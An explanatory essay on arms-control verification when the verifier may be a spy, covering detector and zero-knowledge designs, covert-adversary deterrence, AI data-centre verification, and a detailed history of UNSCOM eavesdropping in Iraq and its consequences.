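# Treaty verification when the verifier may be a spy

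## What does it mean to treat the verifier as a possible spy?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the member states of an international agreement can assess each other's compliance. Some checks need no permission, such as photographing a rival's missile fields from orbit. Arms controllers call the satellites and sensors used for such checks *national technical means*. The American-Soviet missile agreements of 1972 relied on these alone, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). Other checks need the inspected state's cooperation because what must be checked is inside a building or a computer.

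The *host* is the state being inspected. The *verifier* is the party that demands the evidence, and it may be a rival government or a third party such as an international agency. An *inspector* is a person who works for the verifier. Technical papers usually call the host the *prover*, a term that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security.

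Cooperation puts the verifier's people and instruments inside the host's installations. This creates a risk that the verifier will spy, in addition to the risk that the host will cheat. Treating the verifier as a possible spy means designing each check on the assumption that the verifier will try to learn more than the agreement entitles it to. This assumption is an old precaution and needs no evidence against any particular inspector. According to *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), the Soviet Union responded to American inspection proposals in the 1950s by charging that they would set spies loose on its territory. Iraq later made much the same accusation against UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched it for banned weapons in the 1990s.

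### Each state plays both parts

In a mutual agreement, every state is both host and verifier. Each wants extensive access abroad while protecting its own secrets at home, and the same treaty text has to provide for both.

The Reagan administration faced this problem in 1987. It had spent six years accusing the Soviet Union of breaking arms agreements and demanding on-site inspection in any new one. Then Moscow seemed ready to accept inspection in a treaty banning medium-range nuclear missiles. Secretary of State George Shultz said verification was easy to talk about, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter." American officials told the Los Angeles Times that their own offer would station 200 Soviet inspectors at between six and fourteen American sites that made, stored or maintained missiles. The president had meanwhile vowed to reduce Soviet opportunities for espionage.

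Officials and analysts disagreed about who would gain more from inspections. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, argued that because the United States was much more open, its inspectors would learn more than Soviet ones would. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether a permanent Soviet presence was worth the espionage risk. He saw no point in hunting for hidden weapons, because Americans could inspect many secret sites and still not be sure, while Soviet inspectors got into American ones. If Perle was right, equal access would reveal more about the Soviet Union than about the United States, which gave the Soviets a reason to refuse even if they had nothing illegal to hide.

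The United States and Russia did sign a treaty. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, recounts that for two decades American inspectors sat outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left an American plant in Utah.

The United States organises the work in a way that reflects this double role. Under New START, the now expired treaty on long-range nuclear forces, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent inspectors to Russian strategic sites and also escorted Russian teams around American ones, according to its *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate* page. In *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), the Department of Defense put the same agency in charge of preparing American sites for foreign inspectors, with teams of advisers, counterintelligence support and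 studies of what an inspection might expose.

When inspections are reciprocal, a negotiator who asks for a right abroad must grant it at home, and this keeps inspection rules narrow. Mayhew and colleagues note that inspection protocols forbid whatever they do not explicitly allow. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the *transparency-security trade-off*, in which states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure. When only one side is inspected, as in Iraq, the verifying side does not face this trade-off and has less reason to restrain itself.

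### Completeness, soundness and leakage

Suppose an agreement bans a certain object, and the host declares that a locked room does not contain one. A check of that claim is *complete* if an honest host passes it, and *sound* if it very probably exposes a cheating host. Its *leakage* is whatever the verifier learns beyond the agreed answer, which here is yes or no.

Full entry is complete and sound, because inspectors open every cabinet and either find the object or don't, but they also see everything else in the room. If the door stays sealed, nothing leaks, but the verifier has only the host's word. A compromise is a detector that both sides trust, with a single lamp that lights if the banned object is present. If the device does only what its makers promised, the inspector learns one yes or no and nothing else about the room. However, soundness now depends on the detector, which may miss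 an object of unexpected make or one behind good shielding. The host must also be satisfied that the device keeps no secret record (*certification*), and the verifier that nobody has rigged the lamp (*authentication*).

Each of the three properties can fail while the other two hold. If the lamp that signals cheating is disconnected, every honest host passes and nothing leaks, but every cheat passes too. If the lamp is always on, every cheat is caught, but honest hosts also fail. If the lamp works correctly but a recorder is hidden in the casing, the check is complete and sound, but the verifier leaves with a record of what is in the room.

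Poor completeness is a nuisance for the host, and it also helps a verifier who is a spy, because each false alarm gives the spy a pretext for demanding a closer look.

Designers of nuclear warhead checks use the same three tests. They must confirm that an object bound for dismantlement is a real warhead without revealing how it is built. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian compare rival methods on these tests in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018). A Princeton method leaked almost nothing when the warhead was real, but in its original form it could not distinguish isotopes of the same element, so a well-chosen fake might pass. Their own group's method at MIT is strong against such fakes, but the inspector keeps scrambled measurements instead of only a yes or no, and they concede that it is uncertain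 how well the method protects secrets.

### What a host has to lose

Weapon designs are the classic example of a secret that a verifier might try to learn. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) describes the usual fear that an adversary who knows how a warhead is built can tune its countermeasures and weaken the deterrent. Vavrek and colleagues add that the same knowledge could help another state build its own weapons.

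The location of forces is harder to protect because treaties often require states to declare it. Mayhew and colleagues point out that detailed, current data on missiles and bombers is as useful for targeting as it is for verification. Allowing inspectors into palaces, bunkers or command posts creates a similar risk for leaders, because floor plans, guard routines and the position of communications equipment would help a rival eavesdrop on a government or kill its members.

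Commercial secrets matter most in civilian industry. According to Mayhew and colleagues, confidentiality measures at nuclear power and fuel plants under international safeguards exist mainly to stop the theft of intellectual property, such as the design of an industrial process. A competitor with that design could skip years of development.

AI data centres hold both commercial and military secrets. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, and training and user data. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A rival who copied them could run the model without paying to train it, remove its safeguards, and search in private for inputs that make it fail. Training methods would help the rival build its next model, and user data would expose the people and firms that rely on the system.

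These secrets differ in size and in how long they stay valuable. The coordinates of a missile launcher fit in a few dozen bits and are out of date once the launcher moves. A warhead design may stay valuable for decades. The weights of a leading AI model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a channel far too narrow to carry them could still reveal a bunker's location. Whether a check leaks too much therefore depends on what else is near the item being inspected.

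### How far will the verifier go?

Cryptographers have terms for how an untrusted party might behave. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties who want to compute a joint result from their private data without revealing that data to each other. An inspection has the same form, with the verdict on compliance as the joint result.

A *rule-following* (or "semi-honest") verifier carries out every step as agreed but studies everything it sees. Its inspectors count the missiles, touch nothing, and later write down everything they remember about the base. A *covert* verifier breaks the rules if it expects to escape notice, for instance by hiding a recorder in the detector. An *openly malicious* verifier breaks them whether or not anyone notices. It might force open a cabinet, photograph the papers and leave the country.

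Many secrecy proofs show only that an inspection reveals no secrets through its messages and readings if the verifier follows the rules. The one-lamp detector passes this test with or without a recorder, because the test assumes there is no recorder. Aumann and Lindell consider the assumption that parties follow the rules suitable only where they essentially trust each other and want to guard against accidental leaks, and rival states lack that trust almost by definition.

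Vavrek and colleagues warn that it is exceedingly difficult to show that an electronic device has no hidden functions, and that doing so to everyone's satisfaction may never be possible. An inspector could use a hidden function to extract secrets, and a host could use one to fake a pass. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) starts from a worst case in which the host and verifier are hostile states with the best cyberattack capabilities in the world, each state colludes with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is trying to steal weights, code and training data.

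Any joint computation can in principle be fully protected against openly malicious parties, but Aumann and Lindell judged in 2010 that very few methods for doing this were efficient enough to use. They proposed the covert adversary as a compromise, and thought it fairly described much of politics and diplomacy, where institutions will cheat but cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

Their guarantee depends on a *deterrence factor*, ε, between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability *p*, the honest side detects cheating with probability at least ε × *p*. If ε is one half, a way of cheating that would succeed 80 per cent of the time has at least a 40 per cent chance of being detected.

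The chance of catching a cheater comes from random checking. In the method, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them. The parties then use the unopened copy for the actual computation. Someone who doctors one of ℓ copies escapes only if that copy stays closed, a chance of 1 in ℓ. The method also splits each bit of private input into *m* random pieces to block another attack, and the overall chance of catching a cheater is ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*)). Three copies and three pieces give one half, and ten of each give about nine tenths, so stronger deterrence takes more work. A host could apply the same idea to hardware by asking the verifier for ten identical detectors, taking nine apart and using the tenth.

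Cankaya applies this to treaties and concludes that defenders can add imperfect layers of detection until cheating is no longer worthwhile, because a covert attacker is finished after a single failure, while an open one can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being exposed, the chance that ten in a row go unnoticed is about one in a thousand.

The threat of detection offers less reassurance against spying than against cheating, because one success may be enough and nobody can take a secret back. Cankaya's condition for deterrence is that the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If a state values a warhead design more than its reputation, even detection that is certain, but comes too late to stop the theft, will not deter it. This is why the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions matters here. Under that definition,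 a cheater whom the honest side detects learns nothing, while under the weaker two it may keep what it took.

Cankaya adds two difficulties. First, a spy agency can rehearse attacks on a replica and use only the reliable ones at the real site. Second, a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was an attack, a software fault or a cosmic ray. A verifier that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear, but a partner that treats every malfunction as treachery will soon lose the agreement. The covert model also assumes that the verifier values its standing in the treaty. A state that has already decided to leave no longer cares about being exposed, so the host needs walls, guards and the power to deny it access.

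### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a procedure for convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

A game with two balls shows how it can work. The balls feel identical, and the host claims that they differ in colour. The inspector, who is colour-blind, shows the host ball one and ball two, puts both behind their back, tosses a coin to pick one and holds it up. The host says which ball it is. If the colours differ, the host is right every time, so the game is complete. If the colours are the same, the host can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in ten rounds out of ten is 1 in 1,024, so the game is sound. The inspector never learns which ball is which colour.

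Cryptographers usually show that such a procedure leaks nothing by describing a *simulator*. *NP-Completeness and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof of Hotaru Beam* (2026), a paper on a logic puzzle, explains it as a method that produces a convincing record of the exchange without access to the secret. In the ball game, the inspector could write such a record alone by tossing a coin ten times and noting the right answer beside each toss. Because the inspector could produce this record without the host, it contains none of the host's secrets.

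But the argument assumes that the inspector follows the rules. Suppose the inspector instead holds up a third ball, bought as red. If the host answers "one", the inspector learns that ball one is red. The game therefore protects the secret only from a verifier who follows the rules, a weaker property that cryptographers call *honest-verifier* zero knowledge. The full definition requires secrecy against any computationally feasible strategy the verifier might use. To achieve that here, the host needs a further step that forces the inspector to show that the ball came from the original pair.

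Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014) state that anything with an efficient proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that there are functions which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This theorem applies to mathematical statements, but whether a room is empty or a warhead is genuine has to be measured physically, with an instrument that may leak secrets. One answer is never to record the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that compared objects using neutrons and non-electronic detectors, without acquiring data about either object. Mayhew and colleagues consider such methods promising, but caution that they are complex to deploy and unfamiliar to the government negotiators who would have to accept them.

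## Were UN weapons inspections in Iraq used for espionage?

Iraq had no such protections in the 1990s. UN inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, and governments hostile to Saddam Hussein supplied some of their experts and much of their equipment. In January 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had used the inspections to intercept the coded radio traffic of Saddam's security forces and had kept part of the material. Until the day before, officials had denied using such material for American purposes. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported the admission in the Washington Post, in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*.

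UN weapons inspections in Iraq were used for espionage. Within a few weeks, newspapers reported several operations that are easy to confuse. The operations differed in who ran them and whether the UN knew, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### An inspectorate that borrowed its intelligence

The UN Security Council set up its Special Commission, UNSCOM, in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to verify that Iraq dismantled its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. The resolution also tied economic sanctions to Iraq's cooperation with the inspectors. *Sanctions with Inspectors*,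 a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, describes the sanctions as crippling.

More than 7,000 inspectors served UNSCOM over seven years, according to Weiner's *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (1999). Yet the commission never had its own intelligence section, as TIME pointed out. It relied on governments for people who could recognise a missile workshop or a germ-warfare plant, and for clues about where to look. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' successes had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. By June 1992 they were running out of leads.

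That year UNSCOM asked UN members for help. The US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew, and the United States also provided detailed satellite photographs. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who became UNSCOM's chairman in July 1997, told TIME that at least 40 other countries also contributed. Some of the experts they sent were intelligence officers, including a senior KGB man who had served in New York. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) asserted that France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, used inspectors as spies for their own ends, but gave no details.

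Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, said that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their governments or the public (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, Boston Globe). The contract could bind an inspector, but not a foreign agency that decoded a tape for UNSCOM.

UNSCOM began to need such agencies after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Kamel had overseen the weapons programmes, and he described an elaborate system for hiding them. The Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the system, and both also guarded Saddam and his palaces. Inspectors already knew that Iraq often seemed to expect them. According to Lynch, UN officials suspected that Iraqis assigned to work with the UN were reporting the inspectors' movements. The inspectors now wanted to eavesdrop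 on these organisations as they moved documents, components and chemicals.

### Scanners in backpacks, 1996 and 1997

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an UNSCOM inspector, went to Israel in 1995 and asked its intelligence service for commercial radio scanners and recorders. In 1996, Ekeus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions". Lynch wrote that the United States supplied the scanners, but TIME, as well as Lippman and Gellman, traced them to Israel.

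The inspectors carried the scanners around the country in backpacks. They mapped the frequencies that Iraq's security services used, then recorded the traffic. They picked up messages from the president's office, the National Monitoring Directorate (Iraq's liaison with the inspectors) and the two organisations that Kamel had named. Because the messages were in code, UNSCOM delivered the recordings by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States.

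Some messages warned weapons facilities that inspectors were coming and told staff to hide contraband. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the inspectors never got this information in time to act on it, but learned from it how the concealment worked. Lynch's sources described inspectors listening in on radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies from their Baghdad headquarters. Both accounts could be true if the inspectors could follow open channels but not coded ones, although neither article offers that explanation.

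Ritter and Ekeus both insisted that the UN controlled this operation. Ritter said that his team learned a great deal about Saddam's personal security and that "we would dump it." The team may have discarded this information from its own files, but three intelligence agencies also had the recordings and transcripts, and at least one of those agencies worked for a government that was trying to overthrow Saddam. Ekeus said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

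UNSCOM's leaders had therefore approved the scanners, and American officials later confirmed the operation. What each agency did with its copies is unknown.

### The automated device, 1998

By the end of 1997, Butler and his colleagues feared that an Iraqi search would expose an inspector carrying a scanner. British analysts had also tired of thousands of hours of conversation, 99 per cent of which was useless, according to TIME. The United States offered to replace the backpack scanners with unmanned receivers. In March 1998, American intelligence personnel entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team to install them.

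Press accounts disagree about who these people were. Vest and Madsen noted that the New York Times had described a single CIA spy, while TIME had reported that several Defense Intelligence Agency officers planted bugs around Baghdad. The reports agree more on how the equipment worked. According to Lippman and Gellman, it followed only frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for intercepting communications. It relayed the signals to a satellite link in a neighbouring country, which sent them to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation.

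This changed who controlled the information. With the scanners, inspectors had chosen what to record and had held the tapes before anyone decoded them. Now the NSA chose the frequencies, received the signals first and decided what UNSCOM would see. It sent back only partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had supplied complete ones. The United States allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to read the NSA's transcripts. According to Weiner, full access to the system was limited to a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders. That excluded Russia, China and France, the other three permanent members of the Security Council. A protective device like the one-lamp detector limits what the verifier learns about the host, but the arrangement in Iraq limited what the UN learned while the United States heard everything.

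American officials said they passed on whatever was relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM could not check this. Some of its officials suspected that the NSA was deliberately working slowly to hide how good the system was. At one point their suspicions grew so strong that the Americans arranged for UNSCOM officials to inspect the raw material at Fort Meade. Such a visit can show that some transcripts are accurate, but it is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

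Ritter gave a harsher account. He told Lynch that the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw, had "bullied their way in" and had never briefed the UN operation by the time he resigned in August 1998. He told Vest and Madsen that the British had left because the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. An Australian specialist then went to Baghdad in July to operate the equipment. Ritter said this man took him aside and described a huge collection effort that had no feedback and did not fit UNSCOM's purpose.

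Ritter is an important witness but not an impartial one. American officials said they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, citing questions about his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had given classified information to Israel. If they are right, the lack of briefings shows only that he received none. The Australian's complaint is more troubling, but Ritter is the only source for it.

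The basic facts of the 1998 operation do not depend on him. American officials confirmed that the United States had taken control of the interception and kept some of the intercepted material, including some that might help to destabilise Saddam. The motive for the takeover is still disputed, as is how complete the material passed to UNSCOM was. It is also unclear when the listening stopped. TIME reported that departing UN staff carried the devices out in their baggage in December 1998, while Lippman and Gellman saw signs that monitoring had continued after the inspectors left.

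### Antennas in the camera relays

In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a different and more damaging operation, involving UNSCOM's video monitoring of some Iraqi installations. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) describes a remote system of 30 cameras that the UN installed at seven suspect sites in 1995. In 1996 UNSCOM added equipment to transmit their pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. The Post alleged that the American technicians who installed and maintained this equipment were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

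Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* identified two critical differences between this operation and the one Washington had already confirmed: UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and they were meant to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. If the report is accurate, this was espionage by any definition, and the United States deceived the UN as well as Iraq. In Aumann and Lindell's terms, it was a covert attack. Iraq had accepted a camera relay and had no practical way to learn that the box did anything else.

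The evidence for the antennas is weaker than for the scanners or the 1998 device. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the Post relied on documents and unnamed government employees. The White House would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. Its spokesman, David Leavy, said only that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break Iraq's concealment. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said they knew nothing of such an operation. Their denials do not contradict the Post, which had reported that UNSCOM was unaware. The US government neither confirmed nor clearly denied the antennas, and the allegation remains unproved.

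The New York Times reported on 7 January 1999 that American officials had acknowledged placing spies undercover on inspection teams (quoted in Solomon, *War and Forgetfulness*). But officials insisted to Lippman and Gellman that no American on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. In a book published that spring, Ritter wrote that nine CIA officers were in Iraq with an inspection team during a failed coup in June 1996. The inspection had focused on Special Republican Guard sites, and some of the plotters came from the units it was trying to inspect. Ritter called this "a strong set of coincidences", but IPS's *POLITICS-UN* (1999) observed that he made no clear link between the officers and the coup.

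### Denials, and the argument about bodyguards

Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anybody or helped anybody else to spy. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), he added that UNSCOM had accepted technical help, including American help, only in pursuit of disarmament. He may have been sincere about his own purposes, but his account of what happened is hard to reconcile with the American admission two days later.

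State Department spokesman James Rubin worded his denial more carefully, saying that the United States had at no time worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime." Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted that this did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but also produced information useful to Washington.

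Annan's office gave conflicting accounts. The first newspaper reports said that Annan had convincing evidence of American spying through UNSCOM. His spokesman then said that Annan had no evidence of any kind that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence, and that he did not oversee UNSCOM's operations. Rubin blamed the reports on people on Annan's floor of the UN building. Several sources told Lippman and Goshko that Annan's circle wanted Butler gone because it believed sanctions could never end while he was in charge. The leakers therefore had a motive to embarrass UNSCOM, but American officials confirmed the central claim within days.

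The disclosures supported part of Iraq's long-standing charge that UNSCOM was a tool of American intelligence, but not the implication that the search for weapons was a pretext, since the inspectors had found and destroyed real weapons.

The most substantial American defence was that Iraq had made the overlap unavoidable. The same forces hid the weapons and protected Saddam, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so nobody could listen to one activity without hearing the other. Ritter, who disagreed with the government about almost everything else, made the same point on television. Officials added that UN resolutions called on member states to assist UNSCOM, and they described any extra information as a bonus. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that they also blamed Iraq for giving both tasks to the same institutions.

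This is a good argument for why the interception was bound to reveal something about Saddam's security, but it does not justify keeping the information. The United States could have given UNSCOM the full recordings and destroyed its own copies, or let UN staff sort the material, but it did neither. A senior intelligence official asked TIME whether they were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears" if they heard something interesting. To protect the host, an inspection agreement has to require listeners to ignore such information, or at least forbid anyone to write it down.

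The United States was trying to remove Saddam, which weakens the defence further. Leavy said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for that purpose. Other officials told Lippman and Gellman that the retained material was of "scant value" in the campaign against the Iraqi government, which suggests that someone had at least considered using it.

### Did inspectors' files guide the bombers?

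American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December 1998 in Operation Desert Fox. The stated aim was to reduce Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and threaten its neighbours. The defence analyst William Arkin obtained the list of 100 targets and reported in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999) that it did not fit this aim well. Only 13 were facilities for chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Another 35 were air defences and three were Republican Guard bases in the south. The remaining 49 belonged to the regime itself and included palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of particular guard battalions.

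In the 1991 war the coalition hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection, but in 1998 such places made up a fifth of the target list. Arkin attributed the change to UNSCOM's study of the organisations that protected Saddam in the intervening years. UNSCOM had compiled folders on specific buildings and offices to prepare for inspections, and he wrote that these became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used.

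The way the planners chose targets makes this plausible. General Anthony Zinni, the American commander in the region, insisted on bombing only places that intelligence had identified with high certainty. Planners had that certainty about the offices and barracks of the units that supposedly hid chemical and biological weapons, but not about the weapons sites themselves. UNSCOM also had cameras at the suspected missile plants and had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not easily replace.

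Arkin relied on the target list and on conversations with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning. He did not explain how UNSCOM's folders reached the planners, or identify a target the planners would have missed without the folders. Satellites and defectors could have supplied some of the same addresses. Eleven days earlier, Lynch had reported that it was unclear whether the United States had used intercepted communications to choose targets, although the bombs had hit the home of the man who ran both the concealment system and Saddam's personal security. Officials conceded to TIME that the 1998 device had recorded details of possible targets, but said it had helped "only moderately" because the United States already had so many other sensors monitoring Iraq.

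Inspection data probably helped with targeting, but how much is unproved. The folders matter more for the design of inspections than the intercepts do, because inspectors needed to know which building housed which office in order to search it. UNSCOM would have compiled that information even without scanners, and any government that obtained the files would have had much of a target list.

### Does spying explain Iraq's obstruction?

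After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Yet Iraq had kept blocking inspectors who would have confirmed this. A common explanation was that Saddam wanted Iran and other enemies to believe he still had banned weapons.

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz rejected the theory that Saddam was bluffing Iran, arguing in a 2018 article that in the late 1990s Saddam was mainly protecting his own security apparatus from the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use Koblentz's research as a leading case of the trade-off between transparency and security. They report that he found no evidence for the bluff and ample evidence against it.

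The case for the regime-security explanation rests on four pieces of evidence. The United States was supporting coup plots and uprisings in Iraq, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but a tour would also show how his guards protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or Special Security Organization sites. This pattern is the strongest evidence, because a government hiding weapons would block inspectors wherever the weapons were, and by then Iraq had none.

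Iraqi officials could fear eavesdropping without knowing about the particular devices. Lippman and Gellman reported that the officials used code words for people and equipment, so they may have suspected somebody was listening.

The explanation fails for the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding its weapons work. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Saddam at first ordered his scientists to resume enriching uranium after the Gulf War. He changed his mind under the threat of renewed attack and ordered the weapons destroyed, along with the evidence that they had existed. Kamel told the scientist who was preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to include only activities that the inspectors already knew about. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of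 uranium. In September 1991 Iraqis tried to stop inspectors from leaving another site with documents on nuclear weapons work. Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme only in July 1995, and it denied having put the agents into weapons until after Kamel defected.

None of this concealment protected Saddam's bodyguards, and most of it happened before UNSCOM had any scanners. Ritter later alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM from as early as 1992, so Iraq may already have had grounds for suspicion. But Iraq was hiding evidence of weapons in those years, and the inspectors were right to distrust it.

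Sanctions are another possible explanation for both periods. The chapter argues that Iraqi leaders feared every new admission would bring more punishment, and came to believe that even full cooperation would not end the sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found that Iraq had resisted long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. By the late 1990s, the belief that cooperation would not end sanctions was well founded. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

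The two explanations predict somewhat different behaviour. A government worried about its leader's safety would close the palaces and leave the factories open, as Iraq did in 1996 and 1997. A government that saw no reward for cooperating would eventually stop cooperating altogether, as Iraq did in 1998, when it banned inspections on 5 August and the remaining monitoring on 31 October. The chapter accepts that regime security explains some of Iraq's behaviour late in the decade, especially after 1998, when removing Saddam had become open American policy. Neither account easily explains why Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when the danger to Saddam was greater than ever and sanctions relief was no nearer, and the chapter concedes that its own theory fails there. The obvious reason is that an American army was assembling, which made it more dangerous for Iraq to refuse inspectors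 than to let them in.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds that Saddam did not fully control his officials. The regime had to decide how much to reveal when both honesty and denial seemed to prolong the sanctions, and subordinates did not reliably carry out its decisions. A Belfer Center notice for her seminar on the same research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, says that Iraqi officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

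That finding may resolve an apparent contradiction in the eavesdropping story. The inspectors' recordings from 1996 and 1997 reportedly included orders to hide contraband, yet the CIA concluded in 2004, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, that major concealment had ended in 1995. The contraband may have been old documents or security papers, or officials may have been acting out of habit. To inspectors who had just learned from Kamel how thoroughly Iraq had lied, the orders must have sounded like proof of hidden weapons. UNSCOM responded by investigating the concealment system and asking to see more palaces and military sites. Iraqi leaders took this investigation as proof that the weapons issue was a pretext for overthrowing them, and their resistance made UNSCOM more suspicious.

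Coe and Vaynman claim too much when they conclude that, if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them however intrusive they were and the 2003 war would not have happened. Iraq would still have had little to gain from openness if the sanctions were going to stay. Fear of espionage explains which sites Iraq closed to inspectors between 1996 and 1998 better than it explains Iraq's lies from 1991 to 1995 or its complete break with the inspectors at the end.

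### The end of UNSCOM

UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad just before the December bombing, weeks before the first newspaper reports, so the disclosures did not drive them out of Iraq. Iraq said afterwards that it would not discuss the return of monitors until sanctions had ended. The disclosures did, however, make it much harder to argue for sending UNSCOM back.

Russia and China were already calling for Butler's replacement. France wanted an inspection system that did not depend on officials lent by governments. All three had favoured a softer policy before the scandal, which gave them a respectable argument for it. Weiner noted that France and Russia were eager to resume business with Iraq, which owed them billions of dollars. Diplomats told IPS in February that Russia and France would not accept UNSCOM in its old form, whatever a UN review of Iraqi disarmament concluded. Butler announced that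 month that he would not seek another term. Ritter concluded that "the U.S. killed UNSCOM", referring to both the bombing and the loss of American credibility.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which Iraq also refused to admit until 2002. Without inspections, the United States, like other countries, knew less about Iraq. A CIA report quoted by Nextgov in 2000 said that it was difficult to assess Iraq's weapons programmes accurately without inspectors on the ground.

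In 1999 Ekeus had defended the eavesdropping as a UN operation, but by the summer of 2002 he was more critical. In an interview, he accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections for their own political ends, including to follow Saddam's movements, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. On 1 September, while the Bush administration was preparing its case for war, Iraq's foreign minister wrote to Annan about the interview. Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002) shows that Iraq asked for the letter to circulate as a Security Council document.

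## Why would a state that obeys a treaty refuse inspections that would prove it?

By the late 1990s Iraq had no banned weapons, yet it kept turning inspectors away from places where they could have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a case of the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state with nothing illegal to hide may still be safer if it keeps inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman were trying to explain why arms control is so rare when arming is so expensive. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2 per cent of world output. The usual answer is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors, and would do so if openness did it no harm.

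### The model

Their model has two players, a host that may build arms and a verifier that may respond. The two are bargaining over a set of disputed issues, such as territory, and each wants the larger share. The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues for that round.
2. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
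3. A host that accepts then decides whether to pay for an arms programme, which has a fixed chance of succeeding in that round.
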